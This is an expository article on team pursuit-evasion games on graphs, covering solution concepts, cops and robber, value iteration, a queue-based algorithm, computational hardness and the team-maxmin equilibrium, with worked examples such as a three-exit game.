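# Team Pursuit of a Single Evader on a Graph: Solution Concepts and the Problem of Combining Competition with Coordination

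## The game: a graph, several pursuers and one evader

A pursuit-evasion game on a graph models a chase mathematically. The graph's vertices represent places, such as street crossings, and its edges represent direct routes between them. Several pursuers and one evader occupy vertices and move along edges. The pursuers want to catch the evader, who wants to stay free or, in many versions, to reach an exit. All the pursuers receive the same payoff and the evader receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum between the team and the evader. Typical applications are police pursuit, border patrol and surveillance.

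A game between one pursuer and one evader is a two-player zero-sum game, and mathematicians have had a general theory of those since 1928. A team of pursuers adds a difficulty because its members share a goal but choose separately, perhaps without knowing what the others have seen or chosen. How much the team can win then depends on how its members can coordinate, and game theorists have defined different solution concepts for different forms of coordination.

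The mathematical study of pursuit began in continuous space. Rufus Isaacs, an American game theorist, wrote *Games of Pursuit* in 1951, according to ProofWiki's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, and later reworked four RAND Corporation memoranda into the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965). *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) recounts the book's most famous problem, in which a fast car that turns badly chases a slow pedestrian who can turn on the spot. Parsons studied search on graphs in 1978, with an evader whom the searchers cannot see. Nowakowski and Winkler, and independently Quilliot, defined the game of cops and robber, which *Localization and metric dimension for families of highly structured digraphs* (2026) describes as one of the best-known models of the kind. Work on blocking an enemy's routes through a network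 goes back to Wollmer in 1964. In 2010 Tsai, Yin and colleagues, in *Urban Security*, studied such problems on city road networks, where police must protect several targets with few resources. Separately, von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied one-shot games between a team and a single adversary. Celli and Gatti later extended the framework to games with many moves, according to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026).

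### Positions, moves, capture and payoff

In *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) define the game for any number of evaders. With *m* pursuers and one evader, a state lists each player's vertex, so a graph with *n* vertices has *n*^(*m* + 1) states. A hundred vertices and three pursuers give a hundred million states. At each time step, the players move simultaneously, each staying put or going to an adjacent vertex, and these choices fully determine the next state. The pursuers catch the evader when at least one of them comes within a set number of edges of it, called the capture radius. A radius of zero means standing on the same vertex. Some vertices may be exits, and the evader escapes by reaching one.

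The capture rule must specify whether a pursuer catches the evader when the two swap places between neighbouring vertices. *Simultaneously Moving Cops and Robbers* (Konstantinidis and Kehagias, 2015) counts this as a capture "en passant", while the basic model in *Optimal Interdiction of Urban Criminals with the Aid of Real-Time Information* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) counts only meetings at a vertex. The rule must also cover an evader who reaches an exit where a pursuer is standing. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a capture, so the evader escapes only through an unguarded exit.

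Many versions also have a time limit. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software platform for testing pursuit algorithms, calls it the lockdown horizon. After that many steps, the police have had time to block every exit, so an evader still on the road has lost. Real chases are short enough for the limit to matter. In the American pursuit data that Zhang and colleagues cite, about half of the cases lasted more than five minutes and the longest lasted fifty minutes.

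Payoff scales differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues give the team 1 for a capture and 0 for an escape, while Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, use +1 and −1. If every game ends in capture or escape and the payoff does not depend on when, both scales rank strategies by the probability of capture. The choice can matter when there is a third outcome. In the infinite-horizon game of Kumar and colleagues, the pursuers get 0, halfway between winning and losing, if the evader wanders for ever without meeting a pursuer or reaching an exit. In *GraphChase*, the same evader loses when time runs out.

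*Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) notes that it is a standard assumption that all pursuers share one payoff. This excludes, for example, a police officer who would rather make the arrest than see a colleague make it.

### Strategies, equilibrium and value

The smallest pursuit game with a real choice has one pursuer and one evader, who each pick one of two exits, A or B, at the same time. The pursuer receives 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ.

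| Pursuer's payoff | Evader picks A | Evader picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer picks A | 1 | 0 |
| Pursuer picks B | 0 | 1 |

A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness. Here it is "A" or "B", but in a game of many rounds it must specify a move for every situation the player could meet. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. In a game of many rounds, a player can also randomise separately at each decision, which game theorists call a behaviour strategy.

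A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other players' fixed strategies. If the pursuer picks A with probability 0.7, the evader's best response is B, and the pursuer then succeeds with probability 0.3. For a team, "best response" can mean that one pursuer changes strategy alone or that all of them change together, which is called a team best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player gains by deviating alone. The two-exit game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the losing player would always do better by switching exits.

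The maxmin value is the highest capture probability that the pursuer can guarantee. Let *p* be the probability that the pursuer picks A. The pursuer then captures the evader with probability *p* if the evader picks A and 1 − *p* if the evader picks B, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two. It is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. By the same reasoning, the evader's best strategy is to pick each exit with probability 1/2, which limits the capture probability to 1/2. *Some Game Theoretic Remarks on Two-Player Generalized Cops and Robbers Games* (2020) calls the pursuer's guarantee the lower value of the game and the evader's cap the upper value. Without mixed strategies, these values would be 0 and 1.

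By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the lower and upper values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game if the players may use mixed strategies. This number, here 1/2, is the value of the game. It therefore makes no difference which player commits to a mixed strategy first, and every Nash equilibrium yields the same payoff. Lu and colleagues point out that if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium, so each side can work out its own strategy alone. Mistakes can also be measured against the value. The pursuer who picked A with probability 0.7 could secure only 0.3 against a best response, and the shortfall of 0.2 from the value is the strategy's exploitability.

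Linear programming can compute the value from the full payoff table. It finds the largest number *v* for which some mixed strategy gives the pursuer an expected payoff of at least *v* against every pure strategy of the evader. Standard methods do this in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The minimax theorem is for two players. Schulman and Vazirani show in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* that it fails for two opposing teams of two or more members each, where the team that commits last can have an advantage. It can also fail for a team against a single evader if the pursuers must randomise independently.

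### With exits, without exits, and in one shot

In pursuit games without exits, the natural measure of success is the time to capture. Zhang, An and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks*, note that pursuers in such games try to minimise the number of rounds until capture, while police on a road network try to maximise the probability of catching the evader before it escapes. Isaacs distinguished the "game of kind", which concerns whether capture happens at all, from the "game of degree", which concerns how soon. In cops and robber, the game of kind leads to the cop number of a graph, the fewest cops who can always catch the robber.

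A triangle illustrates the game of degree. One cop and one robber start on different vertices and move simultaneously. Konstantinidis and Kehagias show that each should leave its vertex and move to either of the other two with probability 1/2. If swapping places counts as a capture, the cop then catches the robber with probability 1/2 in each round, whatever the robber does, so the expected capture time is two rounds. Without the swap rule, the cop can do no better than guess which of the three vertices the robber will occupy next, and the expected time rises to three rounds.

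Other authors reward speed by discounting, or multiplying the payoff by a factor below 1 for each step. With a factor of 0.9, a capture after five steps is worth about 0.59 and a capture after ten about 0.35. Lu and colleagues use discounting to put pursuit with and without exits into one formal model. When there are exits, however, the team's expected payoff is no longer simply related to its probability of success, because a late escape lowers the payoff less than an early one.

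Pursuit with exits and a deadline is the form closest to police work, and researchers call it an urban network security game. The evader tries to reach an exit before the deadline, and the pursuers try to intercept it. Models differ in how realistically they represent travel on the road network. In Zhang and colleagues' 2017 model, travel time increases with traffic, so a road at full capacity takes 15% longer to travel than an empty one. The evader may also drive slower than the traffic allows, to arrive after a patrol has left. *GraphChase* gives each road its own travel time and lets players turn round halfway along it. Many learning algorithms, by contrast, were built for graphs where every road takes one step.

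In one-shot interdiction, the evader picks a whole path from a starting point to a target and the pursuers pick edges to guard, with no chase. The pursuers succeed if the path uses a guarded edge. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) develops a version for police checkpoints in Mumbai after the 2008 attacks, with targets of unequal value. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same game, with a team of defenders who each choose one edge.

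Jain and colleagues use an example to show that a team's strategy must specify where its members are in relation to each other, as well as how often each place is guarded. Three parallel roads lead from the start to a first target worth 1, and one further road leads on to a second target worth 2. The defender has two guards. An earlier method calculated only how often each road should be guarded: 3/5 of the time for each parallel road and 1/5 for the last one. It then added the probabilities along the evader's route and predicted capture with probability 4/5 on the way to the second target. Two guards placed with these frequencies cannot achieve this, because whenever one is on the last road the other is on a parallel road, and the sum counts an evader who would meet both guards twice. The optimal strategy holds the evader to an expected gain of 4/9.

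Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Layered Graph Security Games*, object that guards in interdiction models in effect teleport to their posts. In their model, both sides choose timed routes through the network in advance and learn nothing on the way. This also shows how close interdiction is to a pursuit with a deadline. When neither side sees its opponent, players have no new information to react to, so choosing a route step by step is equivalent to choosing it all at the start.

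### Who moves when, who sees whom, who can talk

In classical cops and robber the players alternate, each seeing the other's last move, and neither side needs to randomise. When they move simultaneously, they may need to. On a triangle, for example, a cop who moves in turn can step onto the robber, but one who moves at the same time has to guess where the robber will go. Konstantinidis and Kehagias nevertheless prove that the number of cops needed is the same under both rules. In the case of one cop, a cop who knew the robber's next move could follow the turn-based strategy and win within some number *T* of rounds. A cop who doesn't know it can guess. On a graph with *n* vertices, each guess is right with probability at least 1/*n*, so *T* right guesses in a row have probability at least (1/*n*) to the power *T*. This probability is tiny, but the cop can keep trying forever and so catches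 the robber with probability one.

Capture takes longer when moves are simultaneous. On a ten-vertex graph, the computed expected time from one starting position is about 18.8 rounds, compared with a capture time of seven rounds when players take turns. The argument also does not apply to a game with a deadline, where a tiny chance of success per attempt is little use to the pursuers.

Whether moves count as simultaneous depends more on what the players know than on when they move. *Cops and Invisible Robbers* (2012) studies a game in which the players alternate but the cops never see the robber. Since a cop learns nothing from the robber's move, that move and the cop's next one can be treated as simultaneous.

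Sight matters at least as much as the order of moves. Either side may or may not see the other during play, and the literature has examples of all four combinations:

| | Pursuers see the evader | Pursuers do not see the evader |
|---|---|---|
| Evader sees the pursuers | Kumar and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | Parsons |
| Evader does not see the pursuers | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, 2017; Černý and colleagues |

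Other cases fall in between, such as cops who see the robber only within a certain distance. Zhuang and colleagues observe that police may prefer to assume the evader sees everything, because they do not know what the evader can find out and want a plan that works even in the worst case.

The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses a small road network with two exits to show how much a pursuer can gain from seeing the evader. The evader must first pass through one of two intermediate vertices, each leading to a different exit, and a single pursuer waits one step from both exits. A pursuer who cannot see the evader faces the two-exit game again and succeeds with probability 1/2. A pursuer who receives the evader's location in real time waits until the evader commits to one side, then moves to the matching exit and succeeds every time. Tracking does not always help this much. In one urban study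 that the paper cites, police using a GPS system that reports a fleeing car's position every three to five seconds caught 61% of the drivers.

A model with several pursuers must also specify how they can communicate with each other. Lecture notes for the course *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) distinguish three cases, in increasing order of the team's payoff: no communication ever, no communication during play, and private communication during play. Pursuers who can never communicate randomise independently, and their solution concept is the team-maxmin equilibrium. Pursuers who can communicate beforehand can agree on plans and on a secret random draw. If they can communicate throughout, *GraphChase* allows modelling them as one player.

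### What "NP-hard" means

Papers on pursuit games often prove that a problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so small or well-behaved instances may still be easy.

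Linear programming is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table is far larger than the road map that describes the game. Jain and colleagues calculate that on a graph of 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, five guards have about 2 billion possible placements and the evader has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible paths.

In that game, even computing a best response is NP-hard for either side. Jain and colleagues prove the defender's case from set cover, the problem of deciding whether a few sets from a collection can cover all the elements. Guards represent the sets, and the evader's paths represent the elements. For pursuit with exits, Zhang and colleagues (2017) prove hardness by turning a logical formula into a road network. A police car that can turn left or right represents a variable that can be true or false, and the police can block every escape exactly when some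 assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

Small changes to the rules can make the game computationally tractable. Černý and colleagues show that one can find an equilibrium in polynomial time if the evader is penalized separately for each encounter, whereas under the usual rule, where the game ends at the first capture, even computing a best response can be intractable.

### The three-exit game

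A game with two pursuers and three exits can be solved by hand, and the solution concepts already differ in it. The evader and the two pursuers stand on three different vertices. The only edges connect each of these vertices to each of the three exits, A, B and C.

Everyone knows the graph and the starting positions. The two pursuers and the evader each move once, at the same time, and must go to one of the exits without seeing the others' choices. If at least one pursuer goes to the evader's exit, the pursuers catch the evader, even though the evader has reached an exit. The team then receives 1 and the evader −1. Otherwise, the evader escapes and both sides receive 0.

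Suppose the pursuers go to A and B. They catch an evader who goes to A or B and lose one who goes to C. If both go to A, they catch only an evader who goes to A, and the payoff is still 1 because a second pursuer at the same exit adds nothing.

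## When the team can be treated as one player

Three conditions make a team of pursuers equivalent to a single player who moves them all. The pursuers must share one payoff, have the same information whenever they choose, and together be able to carry out any joint strategy, meaning any probability distribution over combinations of their moves. The minimax theorem then applies to the game between this single player and the evader, so the game has a value, which standard algorithms can compute.

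*Selfish Cops and Active Robber* (Konstantinidis and Kehagias, 2018) studies cops who do not share a payoff. In the simplest version, two cops and a robber take turns. The cop who makes the capture receives 1 − *ε* and the other cop receives *ε*, where *ε* is at most 1/2, and all payoffs shrink the longer the chase lasts. A cop may then prefer to delay the capture to make it himself, and in some cases the robber escapes cops who could have caught him by working together. Even equal payoffs do not always produce cooperation, because the cops are still separate players and a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one of them changing strategy alone.

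The condition on information fails when one pursuer sees the evader and another does not. A single player controlling both would act on everything that either saw, and so could do better than the team.

Pursuers who move simultaneously cannot automatically play every joint strategy, even when they all see the whole board. In the three-exit game, every player knows where the others are. The team's best joint strategy is to choose one of the pairs A and B, A and C, or B and C with probability 1/3 each, and to send one pursuer to each exit in that pair. Each exit is then guarded with probability 2/3. An evader who picks an exit uniformly at random is caught with probability at most 2/3, because two pursuers can cover at most two of the three exits. The value of the two-player game is therefore 2/3.

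To play this strategy, both pursuers must know which pair came up. If each randomises alone, they cannot guarantee 2/3. When they have no exit in common, one of them must always go to the same exit while the other chooses between the remaining two, so at least one of those two is guarded with probability at most 1/2. When they do have an exit in common, they sometimes both go to it, which wastes a guard.

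To coordinate, the pursuers need a shared random draw that is hidden from the evader, such as a list of random numbers agreed on before the chase. They cannot use the board for this, because the evader sees it too and can read any signal in their positions. Kumar and colleagues build the shared draw into their model by having the pursuers sample one joint move and each carry out a part of it. Lu and colleagues have the pursuers draw their moves in sequence, so that each draw may depend on the earlier ones. This can reproduce any joint strategy, but each pursuer has to learn the earlier draws before anyone moves.

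If the team has an optimal pure strategy, the pursuers only have to agree on the same plan in advance and do not need a random draw. It is therefore important to know in which pursuit games the team has an optimal pure strategy.

### Solving the game one state at a time

When the pursuers are combined into one player, a pursuit over many rounds becomes a two-player zero-sum Markov game. In a Markov game, the current state and the players' current moves determine the immediate payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In pursuit, the state *s* lists everyone's position. The team chooses a joint move *a* and the evader chooses a move *b*, which together with *s* fully determine the next state *s*′. The team receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*), for example 1 for a capture and −1 for an escape, and future rewards are discounted by a factor *γ* per round.

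Let *V*(*s*) be the value of the game from state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman minimax equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over *π* of min over *b* of Σ *π*(*a*) · [*R*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + *γV*(*s*′)]

Here *π* is a probability distribution over the team's joint moves, and the sum runs over those moves. If the values of all the next states were known, the terms in brackets would form the payoff table of a one-shot game, like the two-exit game, and the players could solve each round separately.

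The values are not known at first, but the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to approach them. His method, value iteration, starts with any guess for *V*. For each state it fills in the table *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + *γV*(*s*′) from the current guess, solves the resulting one-shot game, and takes the solution as the new guess for *V*(*s*). Kumar and colleagues write the one-shot problem as a linear program:

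maximise *v*, subject to Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) ≥ *v* for every evader move *b*, with Σ *π*(*a*) = 1 and all *π*(*a*) ≥ 0

The solution gives the new value *v* and the team's mixed strategy in that state. On a street grid, a player at a crossing can stay or move in any of four directions, so two pursuers have 25 joint moves. The program then has 26 unknowns and one inequality for each of the evader's five moves.

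Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most *γ*. With Kumar and colleagues' factor of 0.95, about 90 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size.

The triangle with one cop and one robber illustrates the method without discounting. The payoff is the number of rounds until capture, and swapping places counts as a capture. In each round the cop catches the robber with probability 1/2 and otherwise faces the same situation again, so a current guess of *v* gives a new guess of 1 + *v*/2. Starting from 0, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the true value of 2. Konstantinidis and Kehagias report that eight iterations bring the result within 0.01, which agrees with this sequence. Their ten-vertex graph needed 90 iterations.

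With a deadline, there is no need to wait for convergence. The calculation starts with the last step, where the outcome is immediate, and works back to the first. But the best move may now depend on the time left, so the solution must contain a value and a strategy for each state at each remaining time. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by solving their small games without the deadline that applies in their tests, so their solutions are exact for a slightly different game from the one they tested.

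### When the players take turns

Alternating moves make the problem much easier. In the classical game of cops and robber, the cops choose their starting vertices, and the robber chooses one after seeing them. In each round, all the cops move and then the robber moves. Each side sees the full position before it moves and doesn't have to guess what the other is doing at the same time. The payoff table at each state therefore has only one row or one column, and solving it takes a maximum or a minimum instead of a linear program.

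Backward induction solves the game. It first marks every state in which a cop stands on the robber's vertex. It then repeatedly marks each state in which the cops are to move and can reach a marked state, and each state in which the robber is to move and every option leads to a marked state. When no more states can be marked, the cops can force a capture from every marked state, and the robber can evade them forever from the rest. Pure strategies are enough for both sides, so cops who share a payoff need only a common table of moves to act as one player.

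The cop number, the fewest cops who can always win, is 1 for a path, where a single cop walks towards the robber. The same approach works on any tree, because only one route connects any two vertices and the robber cannot get past the cop. Konstantinidis and Kehagias find that, in their path and tree examples, the same strategies are optimal when the players move simultaneously and swapping places counts as a capture, although the capture can take longer. On a path of five vertices, a cop who starts at one end and moves simultaneously with the robber needs four rounds, even if the robber starts on the next vertex, because the robber can run to the far end. A cop who moved first would catch that robber on the first move.

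One cop cannot catch the robber on a cycle of four vertices. The robber starts opposite the cop and, whenever the cop moves, moves to the vertex that is now opposite. A second cop can close in from the other side, so the cop number is 2. Every longer cycle also has cop number 2. A triangle needs only one cop, because the cop is always next to the robber.

*Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* (2026) lists several general bounds on the number of cops needed. Aigner and Fromme proved that three are enough on any connected planar graph, which is one that can be drawn without crossing edges, like a road map without bridges or tunnels. For a graph drawn on a surface with *g* handles, the bound is (4*g* + 10)/3. A map with one flyover can be drawn on a surface with one handle, so it needs at most four cops. These bounds assume that the graph has no exits and the cops have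 no time limit. Three police cars that could eventually catch a driver in a town without bridges or tunnels might be far too few to do so within ten minutes.

For general graphs, the main question is how fast the cop number can grow with the number of vertices *n*. Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that it is at most a constant times √*n*. Some graphs need that many cops, so the bound could not be much lower. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Erde (2026) proved a bound of order *n*^(3/4) ln *n* in *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture*. Earlier bounds were all of the form *n*^(1 − o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so none had a fixed exponent below 1.

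Erde's proof first considers a robber who follows a random route from a distribution that the cop knows. The cop predicts where the robber will be later, gets there early, and then walks backwards along the robber's likely path to meet him. By choosing the times well, a single cop can intercept the robber with probability of order 1/√*n*. Some deterministic strategy must therefore stop at least that share of all routes. A second cop stops the same share of the remaining routes, and so on until none are left. This takes about √*n* times the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between two vertices) in cops, up to logarithmic factors. For graphs of large diameter, Erde first uses about *n*/*d* extra cops to confine the robber to a part of diameter at most *d*. The two numbers of cops are about equal when *d* is about *n*^(1/4), which gives the exponent 3/4. Erde developed the initial proof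 strategy with ChatGPT 6.1 Sol, and Geneson independently obtained essentially the same bound.

### A queue instead of linear programs

Lu and colleagues adapt backward induction to simultaneous moves on graphs without exits. Their algorithm calculates a number *D*(*p*, *e*) for each position, where *p* is the pursuers' location and *e* the evader's. This is the number of steps within which the pursuers can force a capture using a pure strategy. It works as follows:

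1. Set *D* to infinity for every position. Then set it to 0 for every capture position, and put those positions in a queue.
2. Take the first position (*p*, *e*) out of the queue and let *d* be its number.
3. Consider each vertex *e*′ from which the evader could have come to *e*, including *e* itself. Check that an evader at *e*′ has no move, including staying put, to a vertex *x* with *D*(*p*, *x*) greater than *d*.
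4. If *e*′ passes the check, consider each location *p*′ from which the pursuers could have come to *p*. If *D*(*p*′, *e*′) is still infinite, set it to *d* + 1 and add (*p*′, *e*′) to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.
6. In each position, the pursuers choose the move that minimises the largest *D* the evader can then reach. The evader chooses the move that maximises the smallest *D* the pursuers can then reach.

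On a path with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4, with one pursuer and a capture radius of one edge, ten of the sixteen positions are captures and enter the queue with the number 0. The position (1, 1) comes out first and adds no new positions. An evader at 2 fails the check because it could go to 3, out of the pursuer's reach. An evader at 1 passes, but the pursuer could only have come from 1 or 2, and both give positions that are already captures. The position (1, 2) adds nothing either.

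The next position is (2, 1). An evader at 1 can only stay or move to 2, and a pursuer at 2 catches it in either case. A pursuer at 3 can move to 2, so *D*(3, 1) becomes 1. A few steps later, (3, 3) gives *D*(2, 4) = 1 in the same way. The remaining capture positions do not change any values of *D*.

The algorithm now reaches (3, 1), with *d* = 1. Against a pursuer at 3, an evader at 1 or 2 has no move to a position with a number above 1. The pursuer could have come from 4, so *D*(4, 1) and *D*(4, 2) become 2. By symmetry, (2, 4) gives *D*(1, 3) = *D*(1, 4) = 2. The last four positions leave the queue without adding any others.

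| *D* | Evader at 1 | Evader at 2 | Evader at 3 | Evader at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer at 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pursuer at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursuer at 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursuer at 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The strategies follow from the table. With the pursuer at vertex 1 and the evader at vertex 3, the pursuer can stay, which allows the evader to reach a position with table entry 2, or move to vertex 2, which allows an entry of at most 1. The pursuer therefore moves to vertex 2, and the evader runs to vertex 4, where it lasts one more round. If the team receives 1 on capture and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of the original position is 0.9² = 0.81.

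Positions leave the queue in order of their numbers, so the first number a position receives is the right one and no position enters twice. The running time is therefore roughly proportional to the number of states. Lu and colleagues compare this with a classical marking algorithm that can take time proportional to the square of the number of states.

### When pure strategies are not enough

Lu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the game's true values and an exact Nash equilibrium if the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The condition is needed because step 3 in effect lets the evader choose its move after learning the pursuers' move. This knowledge gives the evader no advantage if a pure equilibrium exists, but otherwise it can make the pursuers' position look worse than it is. *Cops against a cheating robber* (2024) studies a game with the same rule, in which the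 players move simultaneously but the robber knows in advance what the cops will do.

The triangle with a capture radius of zero is an extreme case. Wherever the pursuer goes, an evader who knows the move can go to a different vertex. Every evader move in step 3 therefore fails the check, and *D* stays infinite for all positions except the captures, which corresponds to a value of zero for the pursuer. The game is actually worth 0.75 with a discount factor of 0.9, and a pursuer who picks each vertex with probability 1/3 catches the evader with probability 1/3 in every round. (Swapping places does not count as capture here, because Lu and colleagues define capture by positions alone.) The algorithm detects only what Konstantinidis and Kehagias call sure capture, where every possible course of the game ends in capture, and not almost sure capture, which only has probability one.

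A pure equilibrium may not exist even when the pursuer can force a capture from every position. One example is a triangle with corners X, Y and Z, an extra vertex at the midpoint of each side, and edges joining the three midpoints. The capture radius is one edge. The pursuer is at X and the evader is at the midpoint of the opposite side, YZ. The pursuer can reach every vertex except Z by moving to the midpoint of XY, or every vertex except Y by moving to the midpoint of XZ. An evader who knew the pursuer's move would go to the uncovered corner and last one more round, so *D* = 2 and the algorithm gives a value of 0.81.

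An evader who does not know the pursuer's move has to guess. If the pursuer picks each midpoint with probability 1/2, it captures the evader immediately with probability at least 1/2 and otherwise in the next round. The value is 0.9 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9) = 0.855. No pure equilibrium exists, since the evader wants to go to the corner the pursuer leaves open and the pursuer wants to cover the corner the evader chooses.

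In their experiments, Lu and colleagues count a capture when half of the pursuers are next to the evader, and they report that this rule guarantees capture on all their main test graphs when there are at least two pursuers. This guarantee does not imply that those games have pure equilibria. The algorithm finds the fastest capture that the pursuers can force without randomising, but a mixed strategy may sometimes do better.

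### What an exact solution costs

All these methods have to handle every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of pursuers. This growth seems unavoidable. Lu and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Goldstein and Reingold that deciding whether the pursuers can always catch the evader on a graph without exits is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest yes-or-no problems that can be solved in exponential time. They are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas an NP-hard problem might still have one. The result applies only when the number of pursuers is part of the input. For a fixed team of two, a graph with *n* vertices has only *n*³ positions, and the problem can be solved in time polynomial in *n*.

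A polynomial-time algorithm can still take a long time to run. Kumar and colleagues measured how long an existing equilibrium solver took on a 24-core workstation to solve games with two pursuers, one evader and exits. They counted two positions as the same state if they differed only in which pursuer stood where. The table gives the number of states on each of their four maps, counted this way, and the size of the full game, which matches a team of four.

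| Map | Vertices | States, two pursuers | Solving time, two pursuers | States, four pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 49 | 60,000 | 56 seconds | 13 million |
| Hard grid | 49 | 60,000 | 65 seconds | 13 million |
| Atlanta | 151 | 1.7 million | 2,949 seconds | 3.4 billion |
| Scotland Yard board | 200 | 4.0 million | 23,501 seconds | 14 billion |

The last game in the table, on the map from the board game Scotland Yard, took six and a half hours. The time per state also rose, from about one millisecond on the grids to almost six on the Scotland Yard board. A likely reason is that some places on the board have more neighbours, which makes the one-shot games larger. At six milliseconds per state, the four-pursuer game on the same board would take about two and a half years. Its one-shot games would also be larger, since adding pursuers multiplies the joint moves. On a grid, two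 pursuers have up to 25 and four have up to 625.

The queue-based algorithm is far faster where it applies. Lu and colleagues needed about ten seconds on one desktop processor to calculate *D* for two pursuers on a graph of 500 vertices, a game with more than ten times as many states as the Scotland Yard game. The ten seconds somewhat understate the full running time, because they do not include step 6, which works out the strategies. More importantly, the algorithm solves a different problem, one that has no exits where the evader can also end the game and never requires calculating a mixed strategy.

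Even this speed does not help much with larger teams. On a 500-vertex graph, adding a fourth pursuer multiplies the number of positions by 500. Both groups therefore solve only small games exactly and use the solutions in methods for larger teams. Lu and colleagues solve games with two or three pursuers and use the solutions in training a strategy, while Kumar and colleagues solve games with one or two and use them to guide a tree search.

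## Pursuers who randomise independently: the team-maxmin equilibrium

Pursuers sometimes have to randomise without a shared random draw. The New York City Police Department divides each precinct into four or five sectors, whose officers work independently except in precinct-wide emergencies, as Zhang and An (2020) note in *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games*. Such officers can agree in advance how often each will go where, but each then makes the random choice alone, so one officer's choice gives no information about another's. The team can therefore use only product strategies, and the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) of von Stengel and Koller describes the best it can do with them.

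Suppose there are two pursuers. Let *x*(*a*) be the probability that the first takes action *a*, let *y*(*b*) be the probability that the second takes action *b*, and let *U*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be the team's payoff when the evader takes action *c*. The team's guarantee is its expected payoff against the evader's best response. A team-maxmin profile is a pair (*x*, *y*) with the largest possible guarantee:

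max over *x* and *y* of min over *c* of Σ *x*(*a*) *y*(*b*) *U*(*a*, *b*, *c*)

A TME consists of such a profile and a strategy for the evader that together form a Nash equilibrium. To find the profile, the team has to solve this program:

maximise *v*, subject to Σ *x*(*a*) *y*(*b*) *U*(*a*, *b*, *c*) ≥ *v* for every evader action *c*, with *x* and *y* each summing to 1 and having no negative entries

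The program for a joint strategy is linear, with one unknown for each combination of actions. When the pursuers randomise independently, the product *x*(*a*)*y*(*b*) replaces that unknown, so the constraints are no longer linear. With more pursuers, each product has more factors.

### The solution of the three-exit game

In the three-exit game, the pursuers both miss exit *i* with probability (1 − *x*ᵢ)(1 − *y*ᵢ). They want to maximise the smallest value of 1 − (1 − *x*ᵢ)(1 − *y*ᵢ) across the three exits. The table compares four ways to do this. Each triple gives a pursuer's probabilities of going to A, B and C.

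| First pursuer | Second pursuer | Capture at A | Capture at B | Capture at C | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.618, 0, 0.382) | (0, 0.618, 0.382) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

In the last row, each pursuer has a private exit that the other never visits, and they share exit C. If each goes to their private exit with probability *p*, the team catches the evader at either private exit with probability *p*, and at C with probability 1 − *p*². These probabilities are equal when *p*² + *p* = 1, so *p* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

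No product strategy does better. Suppose the evader escapes with probability at most *t* at every exit, where *t* is below 1/2. Each pursuer's probabilities of staying away from the three exits add up to 2. If the first pursuer stays away from an exit with probability *a*, the second can stay away from it with probability at most the smaller of *t*/*a* and 1. These three limits must add up to at least 2, because the second pursuer's probabilities do. Their sum is largest when the first pursuer stays away with probabilities 1, 1 − *t* and *t*, which gives limits of *t*, *t*/(1 − *t*) and 1. So *t* + *t*/(1 − *t*) must be at least 1, which requires *t* ≥ (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The guarantee is therefore at most about 0.618.

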